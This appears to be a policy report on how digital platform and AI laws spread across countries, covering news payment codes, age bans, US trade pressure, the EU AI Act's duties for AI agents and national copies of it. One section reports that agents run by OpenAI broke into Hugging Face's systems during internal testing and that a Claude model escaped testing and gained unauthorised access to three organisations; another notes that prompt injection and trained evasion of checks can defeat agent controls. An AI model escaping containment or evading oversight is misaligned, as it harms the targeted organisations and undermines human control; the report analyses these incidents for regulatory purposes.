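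Companies have not generally extended DMA compliance to the rest of the world. Apple let iPhone users in the EU install rival app stores from March 2024 but did not allow this elsewhere until December 2025, when it did so in Japan as the Japanese law took full effect. Apple can tell where a customer lives and change the software accordingly, so the product does not meet the non-divisibility condition for a de facto Brussels effect. A government that wants the same benefits for its citizens has to pass its own law.

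### Making platforms pay for news

In February 2021 Australia passed a code to make large platforms pay publishers for news. The code works through the threat of designation. If the treasurer, a government minister, designates a platform, it has to negotiate with publishers. If they fail to agree, each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator has to choose one of the two. Final-offer arbitration discourages extreme offers because the arbitrator would probably reject them.

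Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for about a week while parliament debated the bill. It restored the news after the government agreed, among other changes, to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it. Google and Facebook then signed deals with more than 30 news organisations, and the treasurer did not designate either company.

Canada introduced a bill openly modelled on the Australian code in April 2022, 14 months after Australia passed it, and enacted the bill in June 2023. Canadian legislators could see that publishers in Australia were getting paid, and an Australian government review had judged the code a success before the bill became law. Of the governments in these four cases, Canada came closest to learning from another country's results.

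The lesson from Australia did not carry over to Canada. Meta began removing news from its platforms Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 and was still blocking it at the end of 2025. This was partly because of how Canada had drafted its law. In Australia, a platform could avoid designation by signing enough deals of its own choice, but the Canadian law applied automatically to platforms above a certain size. Meta also said that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it had little to lose. Google kept news available in Canada and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

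Meta had also learned from Australia, and in 2024 it declined to renew its deals with publishers there. That December the Australian government announced plans to charge large platforms, which could reduce the charge by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so a company could not avoid it by blocking news, as Meta had in Canada. The government was still consulting on the plan a year later.

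Few other countries followed. Indonesia issued a looser rule in February 2024 that requires platforms to support journalism. New Zealand paused its bill after Google threatened to stop linking to the country's news. These governments waited for evidence, and the evidence from Canada made the policy much less attractive.

### Minimum ages for social media

Australia passed a law on 29 November 2024 that set a minimum age of 16 for social media, and it took effect on 10 December 2025 (*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions*, a 2026 journal editorial). It covers ten services, including TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty.

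The idea of an age limit for social media spread quickly. At the end of 2023, only one country among the OECD's members and applicants was considering one. The number rose to 12 by the end of 2025 and 25 by April 2026, according to the OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026). By October, more than 60 countries worldwide were formally exploring restrictions, but only seven had implemented a ban, according to Perrino's *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (2026).

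Most of these governments acted before anyone had measured the effects. The Australian regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for over two years. It surveyed them just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026, and published the comparison in July.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
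| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used social media at least daily | about 61% | about 58% |

About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had not yet checked their age, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights*. Few had used a VPN or someone else's ID. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported on a smaller study of 408 adolescents, published in the British Medical Journal, which found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. These results mostly measure how well platforms have enforced the law. eSafety considers it too early to judge whether the policy achieves its aims and will publish further findings until 2028.

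The missing evidence did little to deter Britain from copying Australia's social media ban for under-16s. In late May 2026 insiders expected ministers to choose limits on addictive features over a full ban, according to The Independent's *Britain 'to stop short of full social media ban for under-16s'* (2026). On 15 June the government announced a ban on "the same model" as Australia's. The British Medical Journal study came out ten days later. The government did learn from Australia, where children were easily keeping their accounts, and promised stricter age checks, according to its *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026). It planned to bring in the ban in spring 2027 and have researchers study its effect on teenagers' mental health afterwards, according to its *Growing up in the online world* (2026).

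So Britain learned how to enforce a ban but adopted it without evidence that it helps children. It may also have had domestic reasons, since nine in ten parents who answered its consultation supported a ban, although people with strong views are the most likely to respond.

Some of the apparent diffusion may also have a common source. In 2024 the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media in his best-selling book *The Anxious Generation*. The OECD thinks Australia "appears to have anchored the debate", since almost every proposal sets the limit at 15 or 16, but part of that agreement could come from politicians in different countries reading Haidt's book.

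Jurisdictions agree on a number, but their rules differ widely. These examples of the differences come mostly from Associated Press' *Britain is banning children from using social media* (2026) and from Perrino.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Under-16s must link their accounts to a guardian; no infinite scroll or autoplay | In force since March 2026 |
| Indonesia | No accounts for under-16s on platforms judged risky, including the gaming platform Roblox | Announced March 2026 and in force |
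| Malaysia | Large platforms must block under-16s, using government ID | Postponed from June 2026 to January 2027 |
| Canada | A new regulator could ban accounts for under-16s unless companies show that they can remove harmful content | Bill introduced June 2026 |
| France | No social media for under-15s | Struck down August 2026 |
| EU | No accounts for under-13s; parent-run "mini accounts" from 13 to 15 | Proposed September 2026 |

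Environmental rules tended to set different numbers, but governments regulating online platforms chose nearly the same number and attached different duties to it. A platform can still comply with most of these rules at once by following the strictest, which limits fragmentation. Age checks are the exception, because a check that relies on Malaysian identity documents does not work in Brazil.

Courts and companies have slowed the adoption of social media bans for children more than evidence has. ABC News' *France's top court blocks under-15 social media ban, citing constitutional freedoms* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council ruled that the French ban disproportionately restricted freedom of expression, though President Emmanuel Macron wants a new version in place by spring 2027. Malaysia delayed its ban after platforms declined to comply, citing the risk of handling identity documents.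 Perrino also notes that Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban, and that more governments now prefer to regulate platform design.

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would replace the national laws that member states are drafting. It would cap the mini accounts at an hour a day, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

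### US pressure on digital taxes and platform laws

The EU rewards data protection laws with adequacy decisions, but the United States has threatened governments to make them drop a law or stop them from passing it.

Its main target has been the digital services tax, a tax on the revenue large online companies earn from a country's users. A company owes it even if it makes no profit. Governments usually set a high revenue threshold, and the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, argues that many designed their taxes this way to target American companies. France has charged 3 percent since 2019.

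The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate foreign policies it considers unfair to US commerce and respond with tariffs. The first Trump administration opened investigations into several digital taxes. In 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed to withdraw theirs, and the United States cancelled its suspended tariffs on their goods, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Turkey and India reached the same deal. But the European governments had promised to withdraw their taxes only once a global agreement on taxing multinationals took effect. It never did, so France and others kept collecting them.

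President Donald Trump revived the dispute over digital services taxes in February 2025 with a memorandum on "overseas extortion" of American companies. The White House said that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act would also come under scrutiny, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025).

Canada passed a 3 percent digital services tax in 2024, with first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed. This case meets the tests for coercion that Simmons and colleagues set out, and the timing makes another explanation unlikely.

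Other retreats are harder to attribute to US pressure. Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026), an opinion article that opposes these taxes, credits US pressure for India's decision to end its tax on online advertising and for promises by Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries not to tax US social media platforms. But India had already repealed a related levy in 2024, before Trump returned to office. South Korea promised in a November 2025 trade deal that its platform rules would not discriminate against US companies. But in September 2024, after objections from industry, its competition regulator had already dropped a plan to designate dominant platforms in advance.

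France yielded only partly to American pressure over its tax on large technology companies. In October 2025 French politicians proposed raising the tax from 3 to 15 percent, then cut the proposal to 6 percent after strong reactions in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France abolished the tax. France was still charging 3 percent in July. Britain also kept its 2 percent tax when it signed a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

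The EU has continued to enforce the DMA. In July 2026 US lawmakers asked Trump to open a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers. It gave Google 60 days to change its conduct (Feng, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？*). On 24 July Trump announced the investigation and promised heavy tariffs.

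The most obvious difference between Canada and the EU is how much each depends on the American market. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. EU members sell mostly to one another and negotiate trade as a bloc, so a US tariff on French wine is a dispute with all 27 members.

It is also uncertain how far Washington can carry out its threats. Trump has threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from countries with a digital tax, but in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) the US Supreme Court read the president's tariff powers narrowly. TaxProf Blog's *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) raises this ruling when discussing how realistic the threat is. Section 301 authorises tariffs only after an investigation, which gives the other government time to negotiate. The administration still used it in July 2026 to impose tariffs of 10 to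 12.5 percent on dozens of economies over forced labour.

The record probably understates the effect of American pressure, because it includes taxes that governments abandoned under threat but not those they quietly decided against proposing. American pressure may also have stalled India's competition bill, but domestic lobbying could explain the delay just as well.

### How platform laws differ from data protection

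Copies of data protection laws were often weaker than the original, but copies of Germany's NetzDG were often stronger and served a different purpose. The German and Turkish laws look similar if compared only on deadlines and fines, but the Turkish law does not better protect a journalist in Istanbul from hate speech. Similarly, a duty to log everything an AI agent does could protect users in one country and help the police watch them in another. Counting the countries that adopt such a duty will not reveal this difference, so a forecast also has to cover who can see the logs and whether a court can refuse access.

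Withdrawal is a more realistic threat from a platform than from most companies covered by data protection law. Almost any online service needs personal data, so a company that wants to avoid a data protection law usually has to leave the country. Meta dropped news in Canada but kept the rest of its business there. Apple did something milder in the EU, delaying several new iPhone features in 2024 and blamed the DMA, while continuing to sell the phone. A company selling an AI travel agent has the same option. If a country requires a human to approve every payment, the company can turn off payments there and let the agent only search and recommend. Small markets are more exposed to this because the company loses less by switching a feature off there.

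American opposition also depends on whom a law covers. The United States negotiated with the EU over data transfers, but it did not try to stop well over a hundred other countries from passing data protection laws, which bind local shops and hospitals as much as Google. It fought digital taxes and the DMA because they mainly affect a few American companies. A rule covering everyone who uses an AI agent at work would be more like a data protection law, while a rule covering only the developers of the most capable models would apply to a few companies, several of them American, and would be much more likely to draw the kind of threat that led Canada to drop its digital tax.

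## How EU law applies to AI agents and to foreign companies

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who sells or uses AI for certain purposes, such as hiring, and separate duties on the few companies that make the most capable models. A foreign company that sells an agent in Europe may have to meet one or both sets of duties.

### Agents as systems and models

The Act does not define AI agents, and according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it does not need to. An agent usually combines a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots, with software that connects it to email, databases and other tools. The Act has rules for general-purpose models and for complete "AI systems", and the Commission considers that both sets of rules apply to agents.

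In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion by checking the definition of an AI system phrase by phrase. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which fits both an agent that asks before every step and one that works unattended. It also requires outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an agent's outputs do so whenever it sends an email or changes a record. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out a category for agents so that they would not have to update the law each time AI designs changed.

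Four groups of duties follow:

- **Bans.** Since February 2025 nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people in harmful ways or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The Commission singles out these two of the Act's nine bans as particularly relevant to agents.
- **Disclosure.** Since 2 August 2026 an agent that deals with people has to tell them that it is AI, and the content it generates has to carry marks that software can detect.
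- **High-risk duties.** Agents for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.
- **Model duties.** Every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models with "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of human control. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can add others, partly on the basis of how autonomously they work and which tools they can use.

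The rules that apply to an agent depend more on its purpose than its design. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that summarises meeting notes has only the disclosure duties, while a technically identical one that screens job applicants is high-risk.

The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. A government that wants to copy the EU's approach can therefore borrow from a general AI law, but there is no EU text written for agents.

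### A hiring agent in Lyon

Suppose a company in California sells an agent to an employer in Lyon. The agent reads CVs, ranks the applicants, interviews the best by chat and emails rejections to the rest. It runs on another American company's model. The AI Act applies to the seller because it sells the agent in the EU. The Act would still apply if the seller ran the agent in California and sent only the ranking to Lyon.

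| Duty | Who has it | Since or from |
|---|---|---|
| Limit decisions made without human involvement (GDPR) | Employer | May 2018 |
| Do not manipulate applicants or exploit their vulnerabilities | Seller and employer | February 2025 |
| Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training content | Model maker | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Make sure applicants know they are chatting with AI; mark generated text | Seller | 2 August 2026 |
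| Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight, secure the system | Seller | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign people to oversee the agent, keep its logs, tell applicants and staff about it | Employer | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Before selling a high-risk system, a company has to check and declare that it meets the requirements. For hiring software, the company can do this without an outside inspector. A company based outside the EU also needs a representative there. Systems on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon if the developer updates the product every few weeks.

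The seller might prefer to offer a general office assistant and forbid customers to use it for hiring. If the employer in Lyon used it to screen CVs anyway, the employer would take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Nannini and colleagues advise sellers of general agents either to exclude high-risk uses by contract and in the software, or to design for the most strictly regulated use they can reasonably foresee.

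The employer cannot wait until December 2027 to involve a human, because Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which probably include job rejections. Even under exceptions such as explicit consent, the applicant can usually ask for a human to reconsider.

Whether other EU laws apply depends on what else the agent does. If it publishes vacancies on a social network, the Digital Services Act may be relevant. If it pays applicants' travel costs, the rules on payment services may be too. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected products, and a revised directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise a company to start by listing every action its agent can take, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects.

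Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group made both the agent and its model. In this example, two companies made them, so French authorities would supervise the seller. They would supervise the employer even if one company or group had made both.

### Requirements that an agent may be unable to meet

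Nannini and colleagues argue that some requirements, including security, are much harder to meet for agents than for older software. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a reliable control, because malicious text that the agent reads may cause it to ignore the instruction. The seller has to build the limit into the connection between the agent and the software it uses, so that a hiring agent that only needs to read CVs cannot delete them.

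Human oversight raises a similar problem. A model whose training rewarded it for evading checks may evade them again regardless of its instructions. Checking afterwards may also be too late for irreversible actions, such as a payment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a person must be able to approve or stop an action before it happens where the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable.

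The hardest requirement concerns changes after sale. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification", and the system needs a new assessment, if the original assessment did not foresee the change and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the hiring agent remembers which applicants managers liked, and after six months it favours graduates of two universities. The seller needs records of how this happened to judge whether the change stayed within what it had assessed, and to show that the agent now in use is the one it approved. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

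This does not amount to a ban on hiring agents. A seller could turn off the memory, freeze the version or log the changes, though this would make the product less useful. Nannini and colleagues worked from the Act's text and from draft standards that could still change, and no regulator or court has ruled on the point. But many sellers still have much work to do. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agent products, in which fewer than a fifth of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than a tenth reported outside safety evaluations.

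### Why the high-risk duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original August 2026 deadline. The package's GDPR amendments are still under negotiation.

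The EU's official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Companies need these standards to turn a phrase such as "human oversight" into tests and design rules. The law also cites the slow creation of national authorities, and the European Commission (2025) gave both reasons when it proposed the delay.

Independent evidence supports this. In January 2026 only one of the seven main standards had been through public consultation, and the standards bodies were aiming for the end of the year. The Commission's original proposal also tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest start dates. The Commission would have had little reason to include that link if it only wanted to relieve companies. Parliament and the member states then fixed the dates, which gave companies more certainty but removed the link to the standards.

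Worry about competitiveness probably influenced the decision to postpone the rules. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, so there was an alternative to delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. The amending law also loosened some permanent rules. For example, it narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products will count as high-risk, and softened the duty to train staff about AI. It cites competitiveness as a reason for simplifying overlapping product rules, but not for the delay. However, it also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which suggests that lawmakers were not simply trying to deregulate.

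The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and in the same month President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules. But the clearest attempt at a trade came on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission had proposed the delay, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to looser EU digital rules. The EU also did not postpone the rules that the large American AI companies care most about, those on general-purpose models, which the Commission began to enforce on schedule.

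Late standards therefore best explain why the EU had to act in 2026, and competitiveness helps explain why it chose a long delay. The delay does not fit the race to the bottom that Simmons and colleagues describe, because no rival had loosened an equivalent law first. American pressure may still have made the decision easier in private.

### One agent for the world or one for each region

The AI Act could still shape agents outside the EU through the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide. Whether this happens depends on the five conditions described in the first section.

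**Market size.** The EU meets this condition, at least for large companies. It has about 450 million people, and the leading AI companies sell there. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content when its rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

**Regulatory capacity.** The Commission has strong legal powers but few specialists. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before those powers took effect. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. Its guidelines often arrive late. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties began. For agents in particular,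 the EU only partly meets the condition of regulatory capacity.

**Strictness.** The high-risk duties are demanding, so an agent that met them would meet much of what other governments are likely to require. Most agents are not high-risk, though. The travel agent in the first section has to disclose that it is AI and protect personal data, which will not be enough in a country that also requires human approval for payments. Foreign regulators may also not accept evidence prepared for the EU. A commentary in Tech Policy Press notes that without agreed testing methods, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily reuse an evaluation report written for the AI Office.

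**Inelastic demand.** An employer in Lyon can't avoid the Act by buying from a less regulated country, because the Act also covers foreign sellers. But it can go back to human recruiters or simpler software if compliant agents are expensive. A company that already runs its customer service or accounts through agents would find that harder. There is little direct evidence on how inelastic demand is, and it probably varies by use.

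**Non-divisibility** is the most important condition, and it applies differently to an agent's model and to the software around it. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so EU duties that affect training or safety testing will tend to improve the model that everybody uses. The software around the model, such as the travel agent's approval step, is easy to vary by country. Most of the controls that Nannini and colleagues recommend are outside the model, which makes them more reliable but also easier to leave out elsewhere.

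Companies' responses to the August 2026 duties fit this division. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, which people everywhere can read. Microsoft changed its internal governance and risk management, which would be awkward to limit to one continent. Anthropic is adding invisible watermarks to text, which a company could in principle limit to European users.

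Product launches offer another kind of evidence. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for its user, in the United States in January 2025. A month later it extended Operator to countries including Britain, Japan and Brazil, but not to the EU, Norway or Switzerland. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out in July 2025, and users in the EU and Switzerland again had to wait. But in October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, worldwide at once.

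No single law easily explains the delays. Britain got Operator earlier than the EU despite having almost the same data protection law. Switzerland had to wait although neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act applies there, perhaps because OpenAI treats it and the EU as one region. Most of the AI Act's duties for agents had also not yet taken effect.

In these cases Europeans got the same kind of product as everyone else, but later. Apple, by contrast, made permanent changes to the iPhone for EU users when the Digital Markets Act required rival app stores. OpenAI's launches are few and early, and a short delay costs a company much less than a second product. Once EU law requires something that users elsewhere would find annoying, such as frequent approvals, companies will probably do as Apple did and add it only in Europe.

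A de facto Brussels effect is therefore likely for the models inside agents and unlikely for most of what users see.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

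Two incidents that summer gave it an early test. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and that OpenAI had been evaluating them internally. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

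The Commission confirmed its first information requests at the end of August. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that it skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

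On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

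Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research. One provision excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and another excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in development. On this reading, the Act does not cover the most dangerous stage of a model's development, when its developer tests it with safeguards off.

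*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, had already set out four legal routes to that result and the objections to them. One starting point is that the Act covers systems a company puts into service in the EU for its own use as well as those it sells. If a lab's staff in Dublin use an unreleased agent for everyday work, that use is hard to describe as pure research.

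An accident during a test is a harder case for the Commission. The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and this accident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

The Commission has a better argument about models that are already on sale. Their makers have a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so officials could treat a poorly contained test as a failure of that duty. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment. This argument would help the Commission with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incidents.

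The duty to report incidents has the same weakness. OpenAI did tell the AI Office what had happened, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the Act required it to. But they think a similar incident in future might not be reportable. For example, if it involved only unreleased models, a company could argue that it had no duty to tell anyone.

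## Which countries have copied the EU AI Act

The AI Act also spreads if foreign legislatures write its rules into their own laws, whatever companies choose to do. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted which parts would spread this way, based on the European Commission's 2021 draft, which had no duties specific to general-purpose models.

### How the 2022 forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung thought foreign governments would mostly copy the Act by choice, because the EU was early, promoted its model abroad and was tackling problems that other governments also faced. They were most confident that governments would copy the requirements for high-risk systems. Governments may disagree about which systems are risky, but any government that singles some out needs requirements for them. A close trading partner would also cause friction if its requirements contradicted the EU's. They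 thought the Act's overall structure would spread less, since many countries seemed likely to regulate AI sector by sector.

| Expectation in 2022 | Reason | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems spread | Every government that singles out risky AI needs some | Partly right: South Korea and Vietnam have similar duties, Japan has none |
| Liberal democracies ban some of the same uses | Voters worry about how governments use AI | Mostly wrong so far: Brazil and Chile have bans only in bills |
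| Disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes spread | People want to know what a machine made | Right, though California had a disclosure law for bots in 2018 |
| China borrows more than the US federal government | China had often copied EU law | Neither has copied the Act |
| Trade rewards matter little | The Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision | Right |
| American rules spread less than European ones | The United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU | Right about US law, but Chile's government now prefers the American approach |

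The last row shows a gap in the theory. Siegmann and Anderljung asked whose strict rules would spread, because companies have a reason to extend only strict rules to other markets. But a legislature can just as easily copy a government that has chosen to regulate lightly.

They also described how companies that already follow EU rules might lobby other governments to adopt them, but found only one clear case, an environmental management scheme from the 1990s. After the GDPR took effect, the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for a similar American law. But the most prominent corporate campaign over the AI Act has asked the EU to pause it.

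### Seven countries compared

South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Japan have passed general AI laws. Brazil and Chile have bills, and Canada had one.

| Country | Text | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since January 2026 |
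| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Senate passed it in December 2024; still in the lower house |
| Chile | Bill modelled on the EU Act | Lower house passed it in 2025; the government filed a replacement text on 4 December 2026 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 |

The next table compares them on six features of the EU Act, using the original bill for Chile and the Senate's version for Brazil.

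| | Risk tiers | Bans | Checks before sale | General-purpose models | Fines tied to turnover | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Four | Yes | For high-risk systems, mostly by the seller | Yes | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Any seller whose system produces output used in the EU |
| South Korea | One special group, "high-impact" | No | No outside check required | Safety duties above 10²⁶ training operations | No; at most 30 million won | Yes; large foreign companies need a local representative |
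| Vietnam | Three | Yes | For high-risk systems | No separate duties | Not in the law itself | Foreign companies active in Vietnam |
| Kazakhstan | Three | Yes | Audits for some high-risk systems | No separate duties | No | Activity in Kazakhstan |
| Japan | None | No | No | No | No fines at all | Foreign companies expected to cooperate |
| Brazil | Three | Yes | Company's own impact assessment for high-risk systems | Yes | Up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, with a cap of 50 million reais | Systems used in Brazil |
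| Chile | Four | Yes | No; companies classify their own systems | No separate duties | No; at most 20,000 tax units, about 1.4 million dollars | At least foreign companies domiciled in Chile |
| Canada | One special group, "high-impact" | No list, but new crimes for serious harm | Company's own risk assessment | In amendments proposed in 2023 | Up to 5% of worldwide revenue | International trade |

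None of the four laws, as passed, or the three bills has a chapter on AI agents. The laws cover agents through broad definitions, as the EU Act does. South Korea, Vietnam and the EU all define an AI system partly by its varying levels of autonomy, wording that all three may have taken from the OECD.

Countries have copied the EU AI Act's risk categories more often than its penalties. Of the seven texts, only the Brazilian and Canadian bills link fines to a company's revenue, and neither is law. South Korea's maximum fine is about 21,000 euros, a negligible amount for a large developer. Seven cases are too few to show that heavy fines cause bills to fail, and Canada's bill lapsed because Parliament's session ended during a change of prime minister. But the pattern resembles what Holzinger and colleagues found in environmental law, where governments agreed on having a policy much more often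 than on its exact settings.

South Korea also seems to have drawn on more than one model. Its threshold for the largest models is ten times the EU's and equals the one in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025. In a survey for CEPA, Anda Bologa writes that the Korean law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy pre-launch inspections, and adds tax breaks and research funds.

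Brazil's bill comes closest to the EU AI Act's full structure, but it may not pass soon. In June 2026 the president of the lower house postponed the vote, saying the text was still being prepared and needed a deal with the Senate (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still in the lower house in November (Caldero 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). It would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, which gives companies another reason to oppose it.

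Outside these seven, Norway is adopting the Act itself, as it does most EU market law, because it belongs to the European Economic Area. CEPA also counts two laws in Peru that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that Peru can enforce them. Switzerland has rejected a general AI law and plans targeted changes to existing laws.

No government has been able to learn from the Act's results. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all had AI laws in force before the EU's high-risk duties, which have been postponed to December 2027. Their legislators could judge the Act's text and the reasons for it, but had no evidence about whether it protects anyone or what it costs.

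### Chile's change of course

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, argues that people use "Brussels effect" too loosely and distinguishes four ways EU law can have effect abroad: it may apply directly to foreign companies, foreign legislatures may copy it, companies may choose to follow it worldwide, or it may enter international agreements and standards. Greenleaf presents Chile as an example of a legislature copying EU law.

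Chile's Senate says EU law inspired its AI bill, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. The bill uses the EU's four levels of risk and would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face stricter duties.

President Gabriel Boric's left-wing government introduced Chile's AI bill in May 2024, when the EU was completing its own Act. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had recently assessed how ready Chile was for AI, and the government presented the bill as a continuation of that work. Chile had decided to legislate and found the EU's detailed text available, much as Corning describes for data protection laws in Southeast Asia. It had no trade reward to gain from copying the EU. Chile made its version less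 demanding by letting companies classify their own systems without an inspection.

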